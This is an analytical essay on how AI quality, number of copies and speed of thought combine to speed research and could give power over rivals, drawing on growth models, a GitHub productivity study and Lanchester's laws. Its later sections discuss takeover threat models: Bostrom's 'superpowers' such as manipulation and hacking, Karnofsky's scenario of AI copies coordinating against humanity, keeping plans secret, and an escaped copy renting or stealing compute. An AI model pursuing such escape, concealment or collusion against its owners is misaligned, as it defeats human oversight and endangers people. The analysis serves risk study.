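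More recent crowds have had mixed results. In 2025 more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw, and he said they had played "very, very sound chess" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). This crowd also had advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*). A year earlier, Viswanathan Anand had beaten about 70,000 people (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). The players and the rules differed, so it is unclear whether the extra 73,000 people made the difference.

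These crowds are an imperfect model for copies of an AI, because their members differed in skill. Kasparov faced masters and grandmasters as well as beginners. Fifty thousand copies of one average club player would have included no one as strong as Krush or Bacrot, and they would mostly have overlooked the same moves.

### What copies have that crowds lack

Copies do have some advantages over people. They have the same skills, so an owner who finds a good way to do a task can give every copy the same instructions and expect similar results. Nobody has to interview them or work out which to trust with the difficult parts. They also start with the same goals, as far as training has given them any, and don't compete for pay or credit. Human crowds are less dependable. Near the end of the 1999 game, some disappointed players proposed a deliberate blunder, and it won the vote. Microsoft, the host,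 threw out the result because of ballot stuffing.

Shared goals don't guarantee good teamwork, as the Minecraft agents showed. Copies that have different instructions or see different text can still work at cross purposes. If training has given one copy a harmful goal, the others probably have it too, so they may be poor safeguards against one another.

Copies can also share what they learn very quickly. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden suggests that an AI could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, merge them by reading everything the copies had written, and then repeat. If each copy wrote 5,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, the writing would take under two minutes, and the model could read all 50,000 tokens much faster than it wrote them. A person reading 300 words a minute would need about two hours to read the same text.

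This makes communication much faster than in a human team, but copies that hold more text use more memory. A copy also passes on only what it has written down, and reading another copy's notes doesn't change the reader's training. If one copy finds a useful method, the others can start using it within seconds, if they recognise that it's better than their own. If none of the ten has the idea needed to solve the problem, merging their notes will supply it only if the notes already contain its parts.

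## How do the three combine in research?

One estimate is that an AI company's research would go 10 to 20 times faster if its researchers were AIs as good as the best people in the field, and it had fifty times as many of them, each thinking fifty times as fast. The speedup would be less than 2,500 times (fifty times fifty) because researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's efforts, fast ones still have to wait for experiments, and some of the work may still need a person.

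### Three imaginary companies

The estimate comes from Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compared three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, counted in years of use of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
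| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Each copy does 50 years of work in one calendar year. To researchers this fast, the company's 10 million chips would seem to run 50 times more slowly, so the table lists AutomatedCorp as having 200,000 chips for 50 years.

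Greenblatt and Lifland ask how long NormalCorp would take to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. They guess at most a tenth of a year, so NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast for the same computing power. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also multiplies working time by 50, but it multiplies staff by 50 instead of 5. They conclude that this step should also speed up progress in AI algorithms at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do much worse than NormalCorp, but doubts that AutomatedCorp would do much better, has to explain why the two steps differ.

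The numbers of copies and their speed are roughly those in the *AI 2027* scenario. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, plus an allowance for better coordination. The company runs its AI researchers on a fifth of its chips, at about ten chips per copy. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that the first AI systems this good might need far more computation per copy, so there would be fewer copies, running more slowly, until costs fell.

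They also assume that the copies think differently enough to find the ideas a varied group of people would. This is a strong assumption, since copies of today's models tend to fail on the same problems.

### Fifty times the staff or fifty times the speed

Economists often use an exponent, $\lambda$, to describe how much efficiency is lost when researchers work in parallel. If $N$ researchers work at the same time, their combined output is proportional to $N^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. With $\lambda = 0.3$, fifty times as many researchers produce only about 3.2 times as much ($50^{0.3} \approx 3.2$).

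Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison implies an exponent of 0.7 for the step from 800 researchers to 4,000, which multiplies output by about 3.1. For the step from 4,000 to 200,000, it implies an exponent of 0.3, which multiplies output by about the same factor even though the step adds far more people.

An exponent of 0.3 is pessimistic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75, following earlier work on economic growth. With that exponent, fifty times the staff would produce about 19 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the penalty might be smaller for AI. When a field hires more people, it usually has to take on less able ones, and Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent penalty to this. Copies of an AI don't get less able as their number grows, but they may duplicate each other's work more than people do because they have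 similar ideas. A commenter on the three-company comparison suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times.

Speed avoids the penalty because a researcher who works fifty times as fast remembers what she has already tried, and each result can shape her next idea. Multiplying 50 for speed by 3.2 for staff gives 160 times as much useful thinking, before counting any improvement in quality. The estimated speed-up of 10 to 20 times is far lower, so it already allows for much of the extra thinking achieving little when the computing power for experiments stays the same.

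Better judgement can reduce the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which faster thinking alone does not. If NormalCorp's researchers spent a quarter of a one-year project waiting for experiments, thinking fifty times as fast would let them finish the project 3.8 times as fast. If they also chose their experiments well enough to need only half as many, they would finish it 7.1 times as fast. Extra copies could prepare other projects during the waits, if the company had spare chips to run them.

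### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The main objection to the comparison is that AutomatedCorp has many more researchers but no more computing power for experiments. Similarly, a farmer with a hundred times the usual water but no extra land would grow hardly any more wheat, while one with a hundredth of the water would grow far less. If today's companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips, SlowCorp could lose much more than AutomatedCorp gains.

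Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the present balance is special. From 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, to 2025, the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold, and both chips and researchers remained useful. Companies also can't hire researchers who think fifty times as fast, so they have never been able to find the best balance between speed and chips.

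Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that AutomatedCorp could train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100 chips. That would take about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 1/400 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise says that past improvements in algorithms have made experiments in general more efficient.

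In the discussion that followed, critics replied that the relevant measure is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, not total computing power. They argued that this number has grown much less than computing power because the largest models have grown too. Methods that help a small model often do nothing for a large one, or make it worse. Researchers could hardly have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write coherently.

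A company could respond by aiming for a smaller final model. If it planned a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP instead of $10^{28}$, it would have enough compute for many experiments near the final size. By one participant's estimate, it would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon make up. The plan fails if important methods work only in models larger than those it can test.

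The two steps might also differ for other reasons. A week is an awkwardly short time to start a project, so SlowCorp may do worse than its total working hours suggest. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving it two weeks instead, and note that fifty uninterrupted years might also be more than fifty times as useful as one. They accept that a few excellent researchers may matter a great deal while additional ones matter less. In that case, SlowCorp's loss of all its best people could matter more than AutomatedCorp's gain, because NormalCorp already has some.

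Another critic pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and too little time to complete a normal training run. A company that had always worked this way would have developed faster training methods and automated much more of its testing. If so, part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change in its circumstances, and a tenfold gap may be an overestimate.

Greenblatt and Lifland also defend their view more generally by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people and have no researchers better than our median. To these aliens, a company like NormalCorp would look the way AutomatedCorp looks to us. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect both steps to help about equally unless we know how close human researchers are to the limits of what better thinking can achieve. This makes it harder to assume that the benefits of speed happen to run out just above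 the human level. But it can't replace evidence about experiments, and the figures of 10 and 20 remain informed guesses.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about technology as a whole. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate that this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the compute available for inference was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort would grow much faster than before.

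To turn effort into progress, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = a\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is total research effort and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$, which they set at 2.4, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. With $\lambda = 0.75$, effort first has to rise about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast. It then has to grow by 40% a year, instead of 4%, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total rise of about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after matching human effort, which multiplies it by ten million in a decade. By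 the equation, that produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The equation assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a version in which researchers first use up the work that can be done in parallel, so that progress grows only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast as it does now. They concede that this makes the case for a century of progress in a decade unclear, especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how quickly researchers run out of parallel work and have to work in sequence.

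They still think such a decade is likely. Mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if drug trials remained slow. Researchers in experimental fields could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the ones they had to run. The prospect of faster discoveries would also encourage people to build more laboratories and robots. Most of these answers depend on better or more varied thinking, which adding average researchers wouldn't necessarily provide.

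### When enough weak researchers don't equal a strong one

In the equation above, $S$ is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

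Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks. *Capability*, written $\alpha$, is the share of those tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency*, written $\nu$, is how much work AI does on them per unit of compute. A company has a fixed human staff, $L$, and a fixed stock of chips, $Z$. Its AI labour is $X = \nu Z$.

These terms don't match quality, quantity and speed exactly. Capability is one part of quality. Efficiency covers the number of copies, their speed, and how well AI does the tasks it can already do. If a model starts writing better code for the same compute, Tadepalli counts this as greater efficiency. He still assumes that many adequate attempts can replace one excellent one, but only within a single task.

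The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how far it can. At zero, the tasks can't replace one another at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, and two limits on research output $R$ follow from the model:

$$R \le L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Under the first limit, research can at most double if AI labour only equals that of the human staff, even if AI can do nearly every task. The second limit applies even with unlimited AI labour. Research can rise to at most 5.9 times what the people would do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and to at most about 370 times if it can do 90% of them.

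Tadepalli then lets AI progress feed back into AI research. Let $A$ now be the level of AI technology:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^\lambda A^{1-\beta}, \qquad 1-\alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \nu = cA^\eta$$

The constants $\delta$ and $c$ set the scale. A larger $\mu$ means that better technology more quickly reduces the share of tasks only people can do, and a larger $\eta$ means that it raises efficiency more. As before, $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work and $\beta$ for ideas getting harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating, with no new chips or staff, only if both of these conditions hold:

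$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

The first condition, on efficiency, is that every time the company doubles the total research it has done, the same chips must supply more than twice as much AI labour. The second, on capability, is that each doubling must also more than double the limit set by the tasks that only people can do.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. AI can take on more and more kinds of task if only the capability condition holds, but it has to divide the same chips among them. In the long run, the slower kind of improvement determines how fast research progresses.

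### Are both conditions met?

Dividing each condition's left side by its right gives a *return*, which must exceed one. Tadepalli estimated the two returns from recent growth rates and then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
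| Both above one | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions held, not the probability that AI progress will keep accelerating, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs. He considers the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

The efficiency estimate compares two growth rates. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year on a fixed set of tasks, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07.

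The first number is very uncertain. Tadepalli gave half the weight to a study that found a 3.2-fold improvement a year in the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That study alone would give a return of about 1.4. Another of his sources retrained old model designs and found that improvements which help at any scale had added only about 9% a year, which alone would give a return of about 0.1. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth had lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

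Tadepalli estimated capability using METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He calculated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people.

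That 60% comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If he had included tasks of more than one hour, the capability return would have been about 1.4 instead of 3.45. Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty in research. Someone can choose a research direction in an afternoon, yet that choice may be harder to automate than a week of programming.

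The model doesn't include experiments, because its chips only run AI researchers. Tadepalli considers this one of its most important omissions. He reports two estimates by Whitfill and Wu of how easily researchers can replace computing power. When they counted all the compute used in research, the elasticity was 2.58, so more researchers could largely make up for less compute. When they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, it was roughly zero. The first result supports Greenblatt and Lifland's reply to their critics. If the second is right, a lack of useful experiments could limit AutomatedCorp long before a lack of ideas does.

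The model also treats faster copies like additional ones, so it applies the penalty for duplicated work to both. If the company could use all its efficiency gains to make each copy faster, it would avoid that penalty, and with $\lambda = 0.75$ the efficiency return would be about 1.4 instead of 1.07. But at very high speeds, the company could run many fewer copies, and researchers would have to wait for experiments.

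In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient, although other forecasts expect such superhuman judgement to drive explosive progress. The model also does not cover the case where AI can do all the research, because it assumes that people always do some of the tasks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their calculation close to that point, when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. Their estimate that running costs fall tenfold a year is much higher than Tadepalli's 2.5-fold, partly because it includes gains from cheaper hardware and larger training runs. With his figure, AI research effort would grow about sixfold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still well above the yearly doubling needed for a century of progress in a decade. Slow experiments and tasks that AI can't do are therefore bigger problems for their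 argument than slower growth in efficiency.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development provides evidence of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared people who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

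The tools came in three generations. The first suggested code as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code under supervision, and the third worked on whole tasks alone. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three, from the earliest stage of the work to the last:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
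| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. These figures are not quite comparable, because only the first includes the third generation, whose effect on releases the study did not measure. Without that generation, commits rose by about 145% and releases by about 30%, so the gap remains large.

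Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding how parts fit together. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by $G$, and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, then the output of that next stage rises by a factor of

$$\left[\theta G^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

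Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the input it receives, and $\sigma$ measures how easily that input can replace human effort there. The estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.25, which is low. If $\theta$ were one half, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

Developers may have started using AI because they were about to do more work anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits settled 23% higher, compared with 109% for people who adopted the second-generation AI tools. The timing of adoption therefore probably explains only a small part of the effect. The number of lines is a weaker measure, since AI tends to write longer code for the same job.

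The evidence on releases is also less certain than the average suggests. Of the three second-generation tools the study examined separately, only Claude Code was associated with a clear increase in releases, of 29%. The study couldn't directly measure whether each release had become better or more ambitious, and it didn't cover software that companies use internally. But data from four app stores are consistent with its findings. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though barely in one store, while total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any store.

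These results weaken one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies. Rapid progress in mathematics can offset slow progress in medicine in an average across fields, but faster programming can't offset slow reviewing in the same way within one project, because the software has to pass through both stages.

They don't rule out the acceleration that Tadepalli describes. His elasticity is for research tasks rather than stages of software production, but 0.25 is within the range he considered. Using 0.25 would lower his capability return from 3.45 to about 1.8, still above one, and leave the efficiency return unchanged. A company whose AI could do half its research tasks could then do at most 2.5 times as much research, instead of 5.9 times, however many copies it ran.

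The stage at which AI helps also matters. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, an improvement near the end of the process passes through fewer human bottlenecks than one at the start. An AI that made reviewing a little faster could therefore increase releases more than an AI that wrote code ten times as fast.

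## Why would each dimension give power over rivals?

A lead in research gives an actor power only if it changes the result of a contest before rivals catch up. Better thinking might produce a plan or a weapon that opponents can't counter. A large enough population of thinkers might overwhelm opponents who are individually just as able, and fast thinkers might act before anyone can respond. These arguments are separate, so evidence against one may not weaken the other two.

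### Bostrom's case for quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what a system would have to do well to take control of the world against opposition. He lists six tasks:

| Task | What success could bring |
|---|---|
| Improving AI ("intelligence amplification") | Any of the other skills |
| Strategizing | Distant goals, reached in spite of intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, and influence over states and companies |
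| Hacking | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Money for influence, services and hardware |

He calls sufficient skill at any of these a "superpower". To qualify, a system must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*. A system that hacks better than any living person doesn't qualify if the world's security engineers, working together, can still keep it out.

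A system might need only one superpower at first. If it was very good at AI research, it could give itself social skills, and if it was very good at strategy, it could arrange for people to improve it. Bostrom thinks it would not need a body either, because a single willing accomplice could probably carry out the first physical steps.

The argument needs three premises: minds much better than ours are possible, better thinking produces much better results at these tasks, and the system stays ahead of its rivals long enough to use the results. Bostrom supports the second premise with the history of our species. Humans have slightly better mental faculties than other animals, which let them pass knowledge from one generation to the next, and the accumulated knowledge made them dominant.

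A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* questioned this reading, arguing that if people became powerful by accumulating culture, the decisive improvement might have been in storing and sharing knowledge, not in general intelligence. Another pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but few of our powers. Someone replied that even Stone Age people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The history therefore supports quantity about as well as quality. Copies of an AI that read one another's notes within seconds could accumulate knowledge quickly even if none was cleverer than a person.

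Bostrom allows that an AI might have some of these skills without the others. He suggests, for example, that a large enough number of human-like minds might have the economic superpower but not the strategic one.

### When is a lead decisive?

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whether the first project to build superintelligence gets one depends on how far behind the second project is and how long it takes to go from human-level AI to superintelligence.

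In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, the slower country caught up one month to five years after the leader. If the step to superintelligence took only days or weeks, even the shortest of those delays would let the leader finish before anyone else had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

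In the intermediate case, suppose the step takes a year and the leader is six months ahead. People do most of the work for the first nine months. Then the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than they do, and the rest takes three months. The leader finishes at month 12, but its rival, which started at month 6, won't reach rapid self-improvement until month 15. The gap in capability between two projects is roughly the delay multiplied by the current rate of progress, so the same six-month delay means a much larger gap when progress is fast.

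In his blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that current language models suggest a transition of months or years at best. Several projects would probably go through it at about the same time, making a decisive advantage less likely. Bostrom's example shows that a one-year transition could still produce a decisive advantage, but only if progress accelerates sharply near the end.

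Pimpale also replaces "world domination" with a test that is easier to check. On his definition, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. The second condition excludes many capabilities that an actor could use but wouldn't. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might serve a terrorist group, but a democracy would never use it. In the early Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. Eisenhower refused because of the number of people who would die.

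Nuclear weapons now make the test harder to pass, because a losing country can still retaliate. Pimpale argues that an attacker has a decisive advantage only if it can leave the opponent's leaders unable or unwilling to order a response, destroy the weapons they would use, or protect itself from the damage. All three require some physical result, such as finding every missile submarine, and it is unclear how much of that better thinking alone could achieve.

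An AI could still do terrible harm without this kind of advantage. For example, an attack that destroyed both the attacker and most of humanity wouldn't give anyone control of the world.

### Karnofsky's case for quantity

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with human-like ability at research and planning all work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would succeed. His scenario doesn't require AI that thinks better than people do, and he leaves aside why the systems might want to overthrow humanity.

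Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million AI copies, which would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies. They could also research how to run each copy on less hardware, which would increase their numbers further. Karnofsky thinks a hostile AI population with human skills and comparable in size to ours would be dangerous enough without superhuman abilities.

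He answers the objection that these AI systems have no bodies by comparing them to an enormous number of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. We should be worried about them, he argues, because they could hire people, operate machines remotely and break into computers. The comparison is fair about what can be done remotely, but unlike people who own their planet, an AI runs on computers that belong to somebody else.

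The argument depends mostly on whether the AIs coordinate. Three hundred million copies working for rival companies and governments would not act as a single force. Karnofsky rejects the reply that competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because he thinks what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. But that comparison is the right one only if the AIs side with each other against their owners. Copies of one model might do so, since they start with the same training, but it is less clear why models from different companies would.

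Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per day of giving the plan away by mistake, it would happen about 300 times a day. Bostrom expects an AI to keep secrets better than a human organisation because its parts would be perfectly loyal, with no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, but loyalty doesn't prevent accidents. Karnofsky expects some AIs to be caught misbehaving but doubts that this would make the world stop using AI. He compares the others to a population before a revolution, which mostly behaves until it sees a real chance of winning. Copies with the same training might not need to discuss a plan in advance if each would recognise the same opportunity.

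The copies' similarity would also help their opponents. The copies tend to fail on the same problems, so a defence that stops one may stop the rest.

Keeping the number of copies low may not remove the danger. If human-level AI exists but people use little of the world's computing power to run it, one escaped copy could rent or steal some of the rest and multiply. Karnofsky describes this situation with an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Quantity then becomes an advantage for whoever can get the hardware, who may not be the system's original owner.

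### Speed and the risk of an accidental war

Suppose an attack on a power grid takes 15 minutes to do its damage. The defenders need 2 minutes to detect it, 20 to decide what to do and 8 to carry out the decision, so they finish 15 minutes too late. If they could think ten times faster, they would finish in 12 minutes and save the grid. Thinking a hundred times faster would only cut the total to just over 10 minutes. If the attack took 9 minutes, faster thinking could not save the grid, because detection and action alone take 10.

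Faster thinking can therefore decide the outcome when it lets a side respond in time, but otherwise it may make no difference. A fast side can also change its plan several times while its opponent is still carrying out one decision, so the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. This works only if the fast side learns the results of its moves quickly and has a good response to them. An AI that relies on outdated satellite pictures, for example, will still make mistakes however quickly it thinks.

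The largest gains come from letting the AI act without waiting for approval, but this could also lead two sides into a war that neither intended. If two states have automated defences that respond to each other's moves within ten seconds, and a commander needs five minutes to understand what is happening, the systems will have made thirty moves by then. If each move has a 1% chance of treating a precaution as an attack, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 26%. If better systems reduce the error rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 3%. Higher quality makes speed safer here, but it doesn't give people more time to step in.

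Something similar has already happened in financial markets, with much simpler programs. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by a further 5 to 6% within minutes, and they recovered almost as quickly. A five-second trading halt on the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall. An exchange can impose a pause on everyone who trades there, but no similar authority can impose one on two hostile states, and each may fear that a pause would give the other an opening.

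The prospect of a decisive advantage adds to the pressure. Pimpale argues that an actor willing to use one would have a strong incentive to take the first available, because competitors might catch up while it waited. A government that suspects its rival would do this has less reason to spend five minutes checking an alarm.

### How many weak fighters equal one strong one?

Military theory has a simple way of comparing numbers with individual strength. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and, independently, M. Osipov in Russia wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of fighters still standing on each side, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be how many opponents each of their fighters can disable per hour. If everyone can aim at any opponent from a distance,

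$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

Each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of opponents shooting at it. Let $A$ and $B$ be the number of soldiers left in each army, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the effectiveness of each soldier. Lanchester's *square law* states that $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, so the first army wins if $\alpha A^2$ is greater than $\beta B^2$ at the start. Army size is squared because a larger army does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

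In a battle of duels, such as spearmen meeting in a line, each fighter faces one opponent at a time and the extra men wait. The quantity $\alpha A - \beta B$ then stays constant. This is the *linear law*, which also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effectiveness needed to match twice as many opponents | 4 times | 2 times |
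| Needed to match ten times as many | 100 times | 10 times |
| Survivors when 1,000 fight 500 equals to the end | 866 | 500 |

The laws are an illustration, not a finding about AI. An owner can restart an AI copy that has stopped working, but an army can't revive a dead soldier. The laws also fit real battles unevenly. The ratio of forces has been a poor predictor of who wins, and analysts sometimes use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise. With that exponent, soldiers in an army outnumbered two to one would each need to be about 2.8 times as effective as their opponents to make the sides equal.

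Still, they show that no single exchange rate between quality and quantity can exist, because the rate depends on how many participants can engage at once. A thousand copies can probe one company's network at the same time, but in a negotiation between two heads of government, each leader can present only one adviser's plan. The other advisers can prepare arguments but can't negotiate in parallel, so extra copies may be worth less than even the linear law implies.

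Effectiveness in these equations is the number of shots per hour multiplied by the chance that a shot disables someone, so a fighter who shoots twice as fast is worth the same as one whose shots are twice as likely to disable someone. For an AI owner with a fixed number of chips, doubling each copy's speed means running half as many copies or fewer. If it means exactly half as many, the side's strength would stay the same under the linear law but halve under the square law, since $2\alpha \times (A/2)^2$ is half of $\alpha A^2$. In a long contest under the square law, the owner would do better with many slow copies.

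A surprise attack changes this, because both laws assume that losses build up gradually while each side fights back. If 500 fighters disable half of a force of 1,000 before it can respond, the rest of the battle is between equal forces. Under the square law, the surprise helps the smaller force as much as quadrupling the skill of each of its fighters.

### The limits of prediction

Better strategy may be of little use if nobody can foresee its results. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses Lawrence's version of this objection, which is that uncertainty builds up in any forecast until more computing power doesn't help. In some systems, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. If it grows tenfold each month, making those measurements a thousand times more accurate extends a useful forecast by only three months.

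Politics looks at least as difficult. Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasting of political events. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the impossibility of the task rather than to the experts' lack of skill.

Sotala replied that a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are already close to it. In a later forecasting tournament, the best participants, called "superforecasters", forecast more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. On the tournament's scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 0. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, about what someone would get by always giving an 81% chance to what then happened. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts 100 days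 ahead.

The questions were mostly about whether a specified event would happen by a certain date, such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile. This is much easier than predicting how an adversary will respond to a plan over ten years, but a strategist doesn't always need to predict that far ahead. Kahneman and Klein describe war and poker as highly uncertain activities in which some moves are still reliably better than others, so a poker player can win most evenings without being able to predict the next card.

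Speed also helps, because someone who can revise a plan every hour needs to predict only the next hour, as long as circumstances let the revised plan take effect. The limits of prediction are therefore a stronger objection to a secret plan lasting years than to rapid reactions during a crisis.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks the marginal return to intelligence depends on the task and on how much time there is. He lists five things that can limit the benefit: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. He doubts that very capable AI would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little because data and society already limit progress.

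In his example of an air force that is short of planes, extra pilots are no use, so the marginal return to quantity is zero. Quality and speed still have returns, because better pilots might get more out of every plane and pilots who think faster might win more dogfights.

A bottleneck that slows both sides reduces the value of a lead. Suppose two countries need three years to build the factories for a new weapon. One country's AI designs the weapon in a week, and the other country's engineers take six months. The AI does the design work 26 times as fast, but the first country gets the weapon only about six months earlier. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may have to fit into existing forces and may not work properly when soldiers first try it in the field.

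Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time. An intelligent enough system could find a quicker kind of experiment, or design better instruments to collect the missing data. This helps an actor with years to spare, but a country already under attack has to use the factories and planes it has.

Social constraints slow some actors more than others. Amodei notes that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get things done faster. A less scrupulous rival would face fewer of these delays, so the more careful side might need a technical lead to keep up.

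Institutions can also respond to a winner by changing the rules. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worried that an AI could trade shares so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make people trade in person with signed paper, before letting one trader dominate the market. That seems right for an obvious, rapid takeover of one market. The reply is less reassuring if the AI's profits are spread among thousands of accounts, or if governments have come to depend on the taxes it pays.

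### Rivals with their own AI, and the power switch

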